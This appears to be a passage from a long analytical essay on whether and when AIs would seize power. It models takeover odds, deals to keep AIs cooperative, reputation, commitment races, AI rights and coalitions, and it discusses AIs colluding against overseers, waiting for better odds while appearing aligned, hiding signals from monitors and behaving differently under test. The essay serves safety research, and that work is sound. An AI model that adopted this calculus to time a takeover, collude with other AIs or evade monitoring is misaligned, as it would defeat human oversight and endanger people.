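Carlsmith's example is an employee who could steal $10 million from her company. She has an even chance of getting away with it, but would then have to live on the run. Suppose she values her present life at 60, the money and the life on the run at 100, and getting caught at −30. If she has no scruples, stealing is worthwhile only if her chance of success is above 69%. If her aversion to lying and stealing takes 20 points off both outcomes, the threshold rises to 85%. Thorstad's reasons for not robbing a bank are inhibitions of this kind, and even fairly weak ones can matter when the odds are uncertain.

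An AI's scruples and its aversion to failure matter much less if it can take over easily and in many different ways. It can usually find a route its scruples allow, and it hardly needs to consider failure. Even if it disliked failure as much as it liked success, a 99% chance of winning would be worth 98% as much as certain victory, so it would try to take over unless cooperation offered at least that much. In Carlsmith's view, this is why the classic arguments can go so quickly from the usefulness of power to a prediction of takeover. If the AI lacks such an advantage, we have to know much more about its goals and options to make that prediction.

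Rivals can remove that advantage from any single AI, but Carlsmith warns that the simple argument may then apply to a group of AIs. Several AIs might find it easy to take over together, or each might be able to break free of human control separately. People who rely on some powerful AIs to restrain another are vulnerable to both. For example, if one company's AI breaks free and people ask a second company's AI to help stop it, the second might take the opportunity to break free too.

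### How to make cooperation more attractive

Shulman made two proposals in case nobody could build reliably safe AIs. Developers could build AIs whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy. They could also commit credibly to narrowing the gap between what a potentially dangerous AI gets by cooperating and what it would get by successfully seizing power. In Carlsmith's terms, the first is a form of motivation control, which shapes an AI's goals, and the second is a form of option control, which shapes the choices open to it.

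An AI that wants only a limited amount of resources can have much less reason to seize power. Suppose ten AIs share the world's resources equally, and each wants 5% and has no use for more. Each AI's tenth already gives it everything it wants, so it has no reason to attack at any odds, provided it trusts that it will keep its share. If it thinks it has a 90% chance of keeping its share, it does better by attacking only if its chance of winning is above 90%. With a hundred AIs, each gets only 1%. If resources have linear value up to the 5% limit, a share the AI is sure to keep is worth a fifth of full satisfaction, and the threshold falls to 20%, still far above the 1% threshold for an AI with unlimited wants.

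Redwood Research proposes a deal for AIs that want something trivial, such as a high score on every task. Developers would give such an AI nearly the full score unless they caught it undermining their control. An AI that gets 99% of what it wants by cooperating, and is 90% confident that the developers will keep their word, would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success were above about 89%.

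It may be hard to find out what an AI wants, though. In a small test of the idea, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 generally denied having preferences. Satisfying the wants that are easy to satisfy could also leave an AI freer to pursue dangerous ones. If 90% of an AI's motivation is a wish for high scores and 10% is a wish for control, giving it high scores may leave the wish for control to guide most of what it does, although it would still risk losing those scores by pursuing control.

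Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) suggests training AIs to have strongly diminishing returns from resources. An AI with linear value and a 50% chance of conquering the universe would demand more than half of the universe in return for cooperating. The paper compares this AI with one that values w dollars at 1 − e^(−0.01w). This value can never exceed 1, so even the whole universe is worth hardly more to the second AI than a few hundred dollars. If it has a 50% chance of taking over and a 51% chance of receiving a promised payment, an offer of about $394, or about 10 cents a day if paid as a wage, is enough to make it cooperate.

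The AI's aversion to risk leaves considerable room for error. If it were 10,000 times weaker, the necessary payment would be about $3.94 million, or $1,000 a day, which might still be a bargain for the work of a superintelligence. But an AI that was too averse to risk might prefer stealing $10 with near certainty to waiting for a larger payment that might not come.

Rivals might try to outbid the developers. Forethought argues that a risk-averse AI would care more about whether an offer is credible than about its size. The AI in the example would choose a 51% chance of $394 from its developers over a 50% chance of the whole universe from somebody else. But the developers would lose this advantage if the AI trusted a rival slightly more than it trusted them.

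We also can't safely test whether aversion to small gambles carries over to a real opportunity to rule the world. Forethought reports early experiments in which language models learned risk aversion at low stakes, and it carried over substantially but imperfectly to hypothetical gambles with astronomical stakes. An AI that hides unlimited ambitions during training would still be dangerous.

Rewards restrain an AI only if it loses them by attacking. Suppose each of ten AIs with linear value receives an extra tenth of all resources in return for cooperating. If a failed attacker forfeits everything, the chance of success above which attacking is worthwhile rises from 10% to 20%. If it keeps the extra tenth anyway, that threshold is only about 11%. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about selection among AI lineages. In its model, alignment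 depends on the additional reward or protection that AIs earn by benefiting humans, not simply on how much they get from humans overall. If humans only restore damaged AIs, this sustains little alignment when damage is rare relative to what AIs give up by behaving well, even if humans restore only the AIs that benefit them.

### When the odds improve

An AI that cooperates only because it would probably fail to seize power has no reason to keep cooperating once it would probably succeed. Forethought accepts that small payments won't restrain an AI that is nearly certain of success, and Redwood Research says that satisfying preferences that take few resources to satisfy won't work indefinitely as AIs become vastly more powerful. Both hope to get useful work out of weaker AIs first. Forethought suggests paying them to admit to goals their developers never intended, or to help align their more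 powerful successors.

Good behaviour is also harder to interpret when an AI may expect better odds later. Suppose one of the ten AIs has linear value and a 20% chance of taking over today. Attacking is better for it than accepting a tenth of everything forever. But if it expects an 80% chance next year, and only a 10% risk that someone else takes over first, waiting gives it a 72% chance. For the next year, it might behave just like an AI with no wish to rule. Redwood Research adds that if developers keep AIs satisfied, people will see fewer real cases of misbehaviour, which could make it harder to convince everyone of the danger.

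Rivals may keep an AI's chance of seizing power from improving as it grows more capable, because that chance depends on its strength relative to theirs. If ten rival AIs all double their abilities every year, each could become vastly more powerful and still be no likelier to defeat the others. Humans who don't improve at the same rate would become easier to defeat, unless some of those AIs had a reason to defend them.

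## Can reputation and binding agreements restrain powerful AIs?

An AI that would probably fail to take over may still gain by cheating a partner or grabbing a neighbour's computers. If it will meet the same partner again, or others who have heard what it did, the loss of future deals may outweigh the gain. If it can bind itself to an agreement, its partners don't have to guess what it will want later. Reputation or binding agreements can make cooperation worthwhile even for AIs that care nothing about each other. But AIs are unusually easy to copy, alter and rename, and a powerful one might gain enough from a single betrayal to escape punishment.

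### Repeated dealings

The chess AI and the pi AI both grabbed because they met only once. Suppose they now share the data centre indefinitely and choose again every day. The payoffs are still 3 each if both hold back and 1 each if both grab. If only one grabs, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes a strategy called grim trigger, in which an AI holds back until either AI grabs, and from then on grabs every day.

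If both AIs follow this strategy, each gets 3 a day forever. With a discount factor of γ, that is worth 3/(1 − γ). An AI that grabs today gets 5 now but only 1 a day afterwards, which is worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Holding back is at least as good when

3/(1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1 − γ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4γ, so the discount factor γ must be at least 0.5. At 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and betrayal is worth 14.

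Slow detection makes cooperation harder. If the pi AI takes two days to notice a grab, the chess AI gets 5 twice before the punishment starts, and the discount factor has to be at least 0.71 for cooperation to last. A known end date is worse. Both AIs will grab on the last day, because no punishment can follow. They then have no future cooperation to protect on the day before, so they grab that day too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day.

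Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Grabbing every day is still an equilibrium, since neither AI gains by being the only one to hold back. Results known as folk theorems show that repeated games can sustain a wide range of payoffs, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. AIs may therefore fail to settle on the same equilibrium, or settle on a bad one. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that in experiments with repeated games, standard learning algorithms have often ended up defecting against each other.

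### Reputation among strangers

An AI that never meets the same partner twice may still have reason to behave well if later partners hear how it treated earlier ones. This is called indirect reciprocity. Suppose a share r of later partners would learn of an AI's first betrayal. Partners who know about it grab, so the AI gets 1 from each of them. The others hold back, so the AI can grab and get 5 from each. Holding back is at least as good for the AI as betrayal when γ × r is at least 0.5, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9, the news has to reach about 56% of later partners.

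A small change near that threshold can end cooperation altogether. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a similar result in a richer model, where news of a defection spreads through a social network. As conditions gradually worsened, the largest group that could sustain cooperation suddenly shrank from all players to none.

Indirect reciprocity, in which AIs cooperate with those that have cooperated with others, requires stable identities, shared records of behavior, and enough expected benefit from future cooperation to make a good reputation worth keeping. The records must also show why an AI seized resources, because otherwise an AI that punished a betrayer could be mistaken for one. Copying, retraining and renaming an AI affect each requirement differently.

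| | Stable identity | Shared records | Future worth protecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Others may not know which copy they are dealing with | One copy's behaviour is evidence about the rest | A disposable copy has little to lose if the others keep its gains |
| Retraining | The same name may now belong to an AI with different goals | Old records become a poorer guide | The AI may not expect to benefit from its good name |
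| Renaming | Nobody can connect the AI to its past | The bad record stays with the old name | A ruined reputation is easy to replace |

If partners distrust newcomers, an AI has less to gain from betraying someone and then changing its name. Suppose a betrayal gains the AI 2 points today, but everyone then treats its new name with suspicion for one day. The AI gets 1 point instead of 3 tomorrow, a loss worth only 1.8 points today at a discount factor of 0.9, which is too small to deter the betrayal. Two days of suspicion would raise the loss to 3.42 points, which is enough to deter it, but honest newcomers would suffer the same loss.

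Retraining can remove an AI's incentive to cooperate even if everyone's records are perfect. If an AI with a discount factor of 0.9 faces a 50% chance each day that its developers will replace its goals, and it doesn't care what happens after that, its effective discount factor is 0.45, so it would betray its partner. An AI that expected to keep its goals, or to have successors that shared them, would have more reason to protect its reputation.

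Copying an AI could give it more reason to protect its reputation if others hold all the copies responsible for what any one of them does. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, suggest that copies with identical goals that can coordinate are best described as a single decision-maker. If one copy betrayed a partner, all of them would then lose future deals. Shared responsibility works poorly if the copies serve different customers, since one customer's dishonest instructions could ruin the reputation of everyone else's AI.

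Copies that meet each other may not need a reputation. If an AI in the data centre believes that a similar AI will probably make the same choice, it may take its own restraint as evidence that the other will hold back too. If it expects their choices to match with probability p, the expected payoff is 3p for holding back and 5 − 4p for grabbing, so holding back looks better when p is above about 71%. Evidential decision theory recommends this reasoning, but causal decision theory recommends grabbing because one AI's choice doesn't cause the other's. Philosophers still dispute which theory is right, and an AI's training may not settle which it follows.

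### When one betrayal could win permanent control

Grim trigger works only if the victim can still punish the betrayer. Suppose a betrayal has a chance q of giving the betrayer permanent control, which is worth 5 a day from the next day on. If the bid for control fails, the betrayer gets 1 a day as before. With a discount factor of 0.9, permanent control is worth 50 from the day it begins and punishment is worth 10, so betrayal is worth

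5 + 0.9 × [50q + 10(1 − q)] = 14 + 36q

Cooperation is still worth 30. Restraint therefore fails once q is above about 0.44.

Greater patience hardly helps, because a patient AI puts more weight on both future cooperation and permanent control. The general threshold is 1 − 1/(2γ), which is 49% for a discount factor of 0.99 and never reaches 50%. The value of permanent control matters much more. If it were worth 10 a day instead of 5, an AI with a discount factor of 0.9 would betray its partner at any chance of success above 20%.

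Cooperation could also end before q reaches the threshold. If both AIs can predict when betrayal will become worthwhile for one of them, cooperation has a known end date, and the other has a reason to betray first. Reputation can therefore govern many small dealings between AIs and still give little protection against the betrayal that would matter most.

### Source code as a commitment

When a choice comes only once, as in a nuclear war, nobody can rely on a later round to punish bad behaviour. For such cases, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed program equilibrium in 2004. Each player submits a program to play on its behalf, and each program can read the other's source code before it acts.

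Suppose both AIs in the data centre submit the same program, which holds back if the other program is identical to it and grabs otherwise. Both programs hold back, and each AI gets 3. If one AI submits anything else, the other's program grabs and the first AI gets at most 1, so neither can do better by changing its program alone. The AIs cooperate even though they meet only once, no authority fines them and neither cares about the other.

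This arrangement is very fragile, because one extra space in either program's code would lead both to grab. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a more flexible program. In the data centre, it would hold back unconditionally 1% of the time. Otherwise, it would simulate the other program's response to it and copy that response.

When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, in a chain that has a 1% chance of ending at every level. When the chain ends, after about 100 levels on average, the last program holds back, and all the levels above copy it. A program that always grabs gets only 1.04 on average, less than it would get by holding back. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, stress that simulation has another advantage. Programs that use it treat opponents that act the same way alike, however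 different their code.

Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the code an agent shows others may not control what it does. If two robots play the game by pressing buttons, one can read the other's program and still not know whether that program controls the other's hand. Similarly, an AI might publish harmless code and run something else. Source code also reveals little about a neural network, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that are hard to interpret. A rival could still run a copy of the network and observe its behaviour. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* extends program equilibrium to players with secrets, whose programs can make both their actions and their disclosures conditional. This might help the AGI with the castle, which needed to reveal some facts and hide others.

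An AI may act trustworthily just because it might be in a simulation. Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss a game in which one player can give another $10. The gift is tripled, and the recipient may return some of the $30. If they play only once, the recipient has no reason to return anything, so a sensible giver keeps the $10. But suppose the giver first simulates the recipient, and gives only if the simulation returns $15. A recipient that can't tell whether it is the simulation may return $15 in case its choice determines whether the real gift is made. The strength of this incentive depends on how likely the AI thinks it is to be the simulation, and philosophers disagree about how to calculate that probability.

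AIs that can't commit all at once might do so gradually, as countries do when they disarm. Suppose the chess AI and the pi AI take turns installing code that caps how often they can grab, and each lowers its own cap by ten percentage points per turn. In their game, each cut lowers the expected payoff of the AI that makes it by at most 0.2 points, and a matching cut by the other AI raises that payoff by at least 0.3. So each has reason to continue as long as stopping would end the process. The last cut is a problem because the AI that makes it gets nothing in return. Conitzer and Oesterheld warn that disarmament needs verification and careful scheduling, and that it can't always reach a good outcome.

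### Threats and commitment races

The ability to make promises credible also makes threats credible. In Clifton's example, a threatener demands resources. If the target gives in, it loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If it refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. Without a commitment, a rational target can refuse, because the threatener would hurt itself by following through. But if the target can see that the threatener's code will carry out the threat upon refusal, the target loses less by giving in.

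The target can use the same method, and the advantage goes to whoever commits first. If the target's code visibly rejects every demand, a threat would only lose the threatener 2 points, so the threatener should not make one.

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that consequentialists can get caught in a race to make commitments as early as possible, with disastrous results if they commit too soon. The post uses "consequentialists" to mean agents that don't care about historical facts, such as whether their present options result from someone's malice. Such an agent will give in to an existing commitment if that is now its best option, so others gain by committing first. An AI that cared about how a threat arose might refuse to give in to it. But two AIs that disagreed about which demands were malicious could still end up in a fight that neither wanted.

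Clifton models the danger as a game of Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or drive on. A driver who swerves alone gets −1 and the other gets 1. If both swerve they get 0, and if both drive on they crash and get −10 each. When neither can commit, the game has an equilibrium in which each drives on 10% of the time, so they crash in 1% of games. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel can force the other to swerve. If both throw out their wheels before seeing what the other has done, they are certain to crash.

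If AIs could read each other's code, they might be able to prevent some dangerous commitments but be more tempted to make others. A country that watches its neighbour closely may discover a doomsday device before it is finished. But a driver in a game of chicken has little reason to throw out the steering wheel unless the other driver can see it happen.

Clifton also suggests that, instead of demanding the whole prize, each AI could commit to fighting only if the other rejects a fair split. If both use the same rule for the split, neither has to carry out its threat. But their commitments conflict if one AI's rule awards itself half and the other's awards itself 60%. A waiting period before commitments became binding might let them notice the conflict and withdraw, but each might then try to decide last.

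Clifton discusses an earlier proposal by Baumann, the surrogate goal, which is something an AI visibly starts to care about so that others will threaten that instead of what it really values. For example, a paperclip maximiser might act as though it hated losing a worthless file. In Clifton's numbers, the threatener loses 1.9 by carrying out a threat against the surrogate, instead of 2, so the surrogate is a slightly better target. If the AI refuses the demand and the threatener deletes the file, the AI loses nothing it originally cared about. However, the AI still loses 5 if it gives in, and the surrogate offers no protection if the threatener realises that the AI doesn't really value it.

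Nobody knows whether smarter AIs would avoid these races. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve (2025)* originally argued that a superintelligence could resist pressure from a rival by making its own commitment before simulating that rival. The author later found a potentially fatal flaw in that argument. The revised claim is that the proposed solution may stop a small overlap between two AIs' demands from growing into a disaster, but it leaves the race itself unsolved.

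### Contracts and property for AIs

Courts can enforce useful promises without enforcing every threat. The law lets people bind themselves to a trade but, as Clifton notes, it typically doesn't let them ask to be jailed if they fail to carry out a threat. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* treats a legal contract as a conditional commitment much like Tennenholtz's program, because each side's promise depends on the other's.

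Salib and Goldstein propose extending this to AIs with goals of their own, which could then make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can. In their model, humans and AIs face the data centre's dilemma with the payoffs multiplied by a thousand. Each side gets 3,000 for peace, 1,000 for war, and 5,000 for attacking an unprepared opponent, so both attack.

Forbidding AIs to attack wouldn't change this, they argue, because owners can already delete or retrain an AI whose goals they dislike, so the AI has nothing further to lose. A right not to be deleted might help, but only under narrow conditions. An AI would obey rather than fight only if obeying gave it a payoff of more than 1,000, and humans would exploit it rather than leave it alone only if they kept more than 3,000. If exploiting the AI yields 5,000 in total, humans can give it 1,500 and keep 3,500, but if it yields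 3,999, no division satisfies both sides. Humans would also be constantly tempted to take the right back.

A contract not to attack would be unenforceable too, since a successful attack might leave no court and nobody to sue. Salib and Goldstein instead hope to keep the peace through a long series of small trades, such as computing time in return for a vaccine. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 trades both have gained more than the 5,000 they could get from an attack.

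That figure leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean more trades are needed, but this isn't true for every discount factor. An endless series of trades worth 3 each has a total value of 3/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor per trade. This total exceeds 5,000 only if γ is above 0.9994. If γ is 0.999, the total is only 3,000. How serious this obstacle is depends on how often the two sides trade. With a thousand trades a day, they would need to value tomorrow's gains only a little more than half as much as today's.

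Trade also has to be worth well over 5,000 before it is a safe choice. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because a side that trades while the other attacks gets nothing. If a lifetime of trade is worth 5,001, each side should trade only if it is about 99.9% sure that the other will too. At 6,000 it needs to be more than 50% sure, and at 10,000 only about 17%. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting rights before AIs become dangerous. Humans would then be sharing profits with AIs they could still control, and giving up something valuable in this way would be evidence that they meant to cooperate.

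Agreements can't restrain an AI if humans have nothing to offer it. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI might hire people even if it did everything better than they do. Suppose an AI searching for prime numbers could maintain its own servers, but doing so would use up enough computing time to find 100 primes. If people would do the maintenance in exchange for a vaccine formula that takes only as much computing time as finding 10 primes, the AI could find 90 more primes by hiring them. This argument depends on which resource the AI is short of. People don't need advanced chips to live, but they do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that an AI short of energy might prefer to take it from people.

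The most worrying objection is that rights would let an AI grow rich enough to win. In the betrayal example, suppose contracts raised the value of cooperation from 3 to 4 a day. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 would then need a 72% chance of permanent control to betray its partner, up from 44%. But if it spent its earnings on weapons, that chance might rise faster than the threshold.

Salib and Goldstein accept that granting AIs rights could delay a conflict from a time when humans might win to one when humans would lose. They would therefore deny AIs the right to copy or improve themselves freely or to keep their activities private, and would invest in human defences. They still think rights are more likely to reduce the danger, because in their model an AI strong enough to threaten people will almost certainly attack if it has no rights. The case for rights would be much weaker if people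 could control such an AI for years without granting it property, or if it preferred peace even without rights.

### Institutions that punish AIs

Contract rights would also make fines possible, because an AI that owns property has something to lose. Salib and Goldstein would set penalties by how much a violation helped the AI move towards ungovernable power, rather than by the immediate harm it caused. An AI that secretly improved its own abilities might owe a heavy fine even if it had hurt nobody.

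In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) propose building enforcement into the systems in which AI agents work. An institution would monitor the agents, decide whether they had broken a rule, and impose a sanction larger than anything they could gain by breaking it. The data centre's fine of 2.5 points was large enough because grabbing gained at most 2 points and every offender was caught. If only a quarter were caught, the fine would have to be above 8 points, which may be more than an AI has to lose.

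One proposed design gives each agent a public status, such as active, warned, fined or suspended. Published rules specify which behaviour changes an agent's status and how the agent can regain its standing. With only two statuses, active and suspended, a minor pricing anomaly would bring the same punishment as deliberate market manipulation. More statuses allow milder penalties for minor offences, but are harder to calibrate and audit.

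Pierucci and colleagues rely on formal sanctions because AIs may lack the moral commitments, emotions and concern for reputation that help human institutions work. An AI without those motives would have no reason to obey a rule it could break undetected. Their proposed monitor reads public records of actions and messages, but they also cite evidence that language models can hide signals in ordinary text and behave differently when they recognise a test. Serious offenders might therefore be the hardest to catch. Sanctions, like reputation, also depend on stable identity, because suspending one copy of an AI achieves little if another can continue under a new name.

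An institution can't punish an AI that has already overpowered it. Suppose the data centre's authority permanently suspends any AI that fails in a bid for control, leaving it with 0 a day instead of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, betrayal is then worth 5 + 45q, where q is the chance of success, and it becomes worthwhile when q exceeds 56%, up from 44% without the penalty. An AI that expected better odds than that would still gain by betraying, even though failure would leave it with nothing from then on.

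The authority would therefore have to be strong enough to keep q low. If it could defeat every AI and every coalition of them, it would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, and everyone's safety would depend on who controlled it. A weaker authority would need other powerful agents to help it against an offender. Each of them would have to prefer defending the rules over staying out of the fight or joining the offender for a share of what it won.

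## Which alliances would AIs form, and would humans be included?

When one AI tries to take over, the others can help stop it, help it win, or stay neutral. People have the same options, as long as they have enough power for their choice to matter. Political scientists have studied how states choose sides, and economists have worked out which coalitions can stay together after they win.

### Balancing and bandwagoning

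An agent balances if it joins the weaker side against the strongest, and bandwagons if it joins the strongest. *Bandwagoning for Profit* (Schweller, 1994) takes these definitions from the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who expected states mostly to balance because they care more about keeping their position than about gaining power. Stephen Walt later argued that states balance against whoever threatens them most. He said the threat a state poses depends on its total power, distance, offensive capability and how aggressive its intentions appear. If AIs behave similarly, one that has just stolen a rival's code might face a larger coalition than a stronger AI that keeps its agreements.

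Walt's reason for balancing, quoted in the study notes *Walt* (2008), is that an ally of the dominant power has to trust it to stay benevolent. It is safer to join partners who can't easily dominate their allies.

Suppose both sides in a conflict offer a small AI a fifth of all resources for its help. If the AI joins the stronger side (bandwagoning), that side has an 80% chance of winning, but only a 30% chance of keeping its word, since it would no longer need anyone. The AI can therefore expect 4.8% of all resources on average. If it joins the weaker side (balancing), that side has a 50% chance of winning and a 90% chance of keeping its word, so the AI can expect 9%. Bandwagoning is better only if the weaker side's chance of winning falls below about 27%.

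Walt expects balancing mainly from states that are strong enough to affect the outcome, have allies available and face a war that is still undecided. An AI too weak to affect the outcome may do better by joining the likely winner.

Schweller objects that Walt looked only at states under serious threat, and so missed those that bandwagon for profit. Italy declared war on France in 1940 mainly to share in the victory, not to protect itself from Germany. In Schweller's view, states balance to avoid losses and bandwagon to make gains. If so, AIs that are easily satisfied should be more reliable members of a defensive coalition than AIs that always want more.

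History doesn't support a general law of balancing. Oxford University Press's *What can history tell us about the future of international relations?* (2019) describes a survey of more than forty state systems over 7,500 years, in which balanced and unbalanced outcomes were about equally common. Europe was unusual in never having a single dominant power. In China, one of the Warring States had conquered all the others by 221 BC, although their system resembled the later European one in some respects.

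Whether others ally against a leading power also seems to depend on what it wants. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, found that European states often allied against the leading land power, but that over the last five centuries states allied with the leading sea power more often than against it. They attribute this to sea powers wanting access to markets more than they want other great powers' territory. An AI that grew by selling services might likewise provoke less resistance than one that grew by taking over data centres, even if both ended up equally strong.

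### Coalitions that survive their own victory

A coalition that defeats a common enemy may then turn on one of its own members. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) models agents who foresee this. Each agent has a fixed amount of power, and a group can expel everyone else if it holds more than half of the total. Expulsion is permanent, and nobody can make a binding promise not to expel a partner later. Each agent wants above all to be in the final coalition, and it prefers that coalition to have as little total power as possible, because its own share is then larger.

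A coalition lasts only if no part of it could expel the rest and then last on its own. Two agents with unequal power can never form a lasting coalition, because the stronger one would expel the weaker.

Suppose three AIs have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two of them could expel the third, but the weaker of the two would be next, so it refuses to take part. All three therefore stay together. Now add a fourth AI with a power of 10. The first three have a combined power of 12, so they expel the newcomer even though it is the strongest. They can trust each other afterwards for the same reason as before. None of them would rather join the newcomer, because it is stronger than any two of them combined and could expel its allies next.

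This is an example from the 2008 paper, and changing the fourth AI's power shows how sharply the result can turn:

| Power of the fourth AI | Final coalition | What happens to the fourth AI |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 3, 4 and 4.5 | It stays, and the AI with 5 is out |
| 6 | 3, 4 and 5 | The others expel it |
| 10 | 3, 4 and 5 | The others expel it |
| 13 | 13 alone | It expels all the others |

Extra power is therefore dangerous for the fourth AI once it becomes the strongest, but decisive once its power exceeds 12. An AI with a power of 10 would gain by destroying more than half of its own computers, if the others could verify that it had done so and that it couldn't easily rebuild them. It would also be tempted to secretly increase its power from 10 to 13.

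In another of the paper's examples, the weakest agent is excluded instead of the strongest. The agents have powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10. The three weaker agents could expel the strongest, but the one with 7 would then be stronger than its two partners together. The lasting coalition consists of the agents with 4, 7 and 10.

Small changes to the rules can also change which coalition forms. If defence were easier than attack, so that a group needed more than 60% of the total power to expel the rest, the AIs with 3, 4 and 5 could no longer expel the one with 10, because they have only 55%. The AI with 10 could instead join those with 3 and 4 to expel the AI with 5. This coalition would last because the AI with 10 would hold 59% of its combined power, just short of what it would need to expel the other two.

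The model leaves out several things that could matter to AIs. In the model, power doesn't change hands when a coalition wins. But suppose the AIs with 3, 4 and 5 units of computing power captured the fourth AI's 10 units. If the strongest of the three took 7 of those, it would have 12 of the 22 units and could expel its partners. The three would therefore need to agree on how to divide the units before they attacked. Code that made promises binding could also hold together coalitions that break up in the model.

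### Would AIs side with each other against people?

Nothing in the model distinguishes AIs from people, but AIs might find each other easier to work with, partly because two AIs trained in similar ways may predict each other well. They could also negotiate in seconds, while a government might need weeks to approve an offer.

Mutual inspection could matter more than speed. An AI may be able to show another AI its code or let it run a copy, but a government can't offer comparable proof of its intentions, and the next government may reverse whatever it promises. This advantage of allying with other AIs is limited, because people can inspect and test AIs too. An AI might therefore find it easier to convince people that it is honest than to find out whether they will keep their side of the deal.

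AIs with unrelated final goals could also share an interest in removing restrictions. An AI that wants to play chess and one that wants to compute digits of pi would both benefit if nobody could switch them off or retrain them. In experiments, some AI models have protected other models, though a shared interest may not be the cause.

This common interest may last only as long as the restrictions do. Once people lost control of the AIs, the AIs would have to divide the resources among themselves, and the weaker ones might regret having lost people as a possible ally. An AI that values human welfare, or expects people to treat it well, also has less to gain from ending human control.

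### Can people prevent collusion?

Collusion here means that AIs secretly cooperate against the people who use them. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, adapted from part of his report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that people can make this very difficult. He envisions systems that answer questions and propose plans, while people choose which plans to carry out. Some systems would compete to make proposals, and others would check the proposals for mistakes or deception.

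Drexler lists conditions that help collusion and conditions that disrupt it:

| Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion |
|---|---|
| Few AIs | Many AIs |
| Works even if some refuse | Fails if anyone refuses |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals |
| Free communication | Few, narrow channels |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions that others can hardly observe |
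| Everyone knows the situation | Important facts are not shared |

He argues that the disruptive conditions are also good engineering practice. Several different systems produce better proposals than one, independent critics catch more errors, and a fixed model that doesn't remember earlier tasks gives more stable results.

A small example shows why the number and diversity of AIs matter. Suppose a group of AIs could deceive its users. Each member would get 10 if the deception succeeded and 0 if anyone exposed it, while an informer would get 3. Staying silent has the higher expected payoff only if the chance that all the others stay silent is above 30%. In a group of three, an AI needs to think each of the two others is at least 55% likely to stay silent. In a group of twenty, that figure rises to about 94% for each of the other nineteen.

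These figures assume that the AIs decide independently. But twenty copies of one model might reason alike, and an AI that expected the others to act as it did would see little difference between a group of three and a group of twenty. In that case, buying more AIs from the same developer would add much less protection than buying from different developers.

Critics reply that the argument underestimates how well very intelligent agents could cooperate. If twenty AIs would all do better by colluding, they have a strong incentive to find a way to collude that their designers overlooked. They might model each other's reasoning and cooperate with any AI that seems likely to cooperate in return. People couldn't easily join such an arrangement, because they wouldn't understand the AIs well enough to know when to cooperate.

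Some AIs might side with people against other AIs, because AIs with unrelated goals are rivals too. But giving two AIs conflicting goals doesn't guarantee this. Suppose each wants the whole universe, which is worth 1 to it, and gets 0 if people switch both AIs off. If they remove human control together and toss a coin for the universe, each has an expected value of 0.5. Both therefore gain from colluding even though they are rivals, unless the loser of the toss would break the agreement.

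Drexler replies that many of the systems he describes wouldn't be agents of this kind. A model that answers one question, has no memory of earlier ones and doesn't know who will check its work has little opportunity to build an alliance. This seems right for the design he proposes, and simply saying that the AIs are intelligent doesn't show how they would get around each of its barriers. Some people who accept his case for large, carefully designed groups still expect two unconstrained superintelligences debating each other to collude.

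The design may be hard to maintain, though. AIs that work together for weeks need memory, shared records and ways to communicate, all of which also help them collude. Drexler's argument is therefore more reassuring about a panel of advisers than about autonomous AIs that own property and run companies.

### What people bring to an alliance

People can offer AIs at least three useful things. Human institutions have legal authority, so they can recognise an AI's property, settle its disputes and give it permission to build. People also run the power stations, chip factories and data centres that AIs depend on. And they can reward an AI with money, computing time or the freedom to pursue its own projects.

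These assets could make people valuable allies even if every AI were stronger. Suppose humanity acts as one agent with a power of 3, alongside three AIs with powers of 4, 5 and 6. In the coalition model, humanity and the AIs with powers of 4 and 5 form the final coalition, which excludes the strongest AI. Humanity is an attractive ally because it is weak enough to need only a small share, but strong enough to stop the AI with a power of 5 from dominating its partners.

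If humanity's power falls below 1, the AI with 5 would be stronger than humanity and the AI with 4 combined, so the AI with 4 would no longer ally with humanity. The three AIs would instead form a lasting coalition and expel humanity. To be included, humanity therefore needs enough power to affect the balance among the AIs, but it doesn't need to match the strongest one.

If there were only two AIs, with powers 4 and 5, the same loss of human power would also be a disaster for the weaker AI, because the stronger one could then expel both it and the humans. The weaker AI would therefore have a selfish reason to protect human power beforehand, for instance by helping people secure their data centres.

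Humans may not all act together. Governments and companies could each ally with a different AI, and an AI might need support from only one of them to get chips and electricity.

Human control of infrastructure is valuable only as long as AIs can't replace that infrastructure quickly. Suppose an AI earns 0.8 units a year by cooperating with people, but could earn 1 unit a year without them once it has built its own power supply and trained robots to maintain it. With a discount factor of 0.95 per year, cooperation is worth 16 units. If the AI earns nothing while it builds the replacement, independence is worth about 12 units if that takes ten years and about 17 if it takes three. In the three-year case, the AI would do better without people.

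Better robots would shorten this delay, and so would people letting AIs run power stations and factories for ordinary commercial reasons. The human position could therefore weaken without any AI seizing anything.

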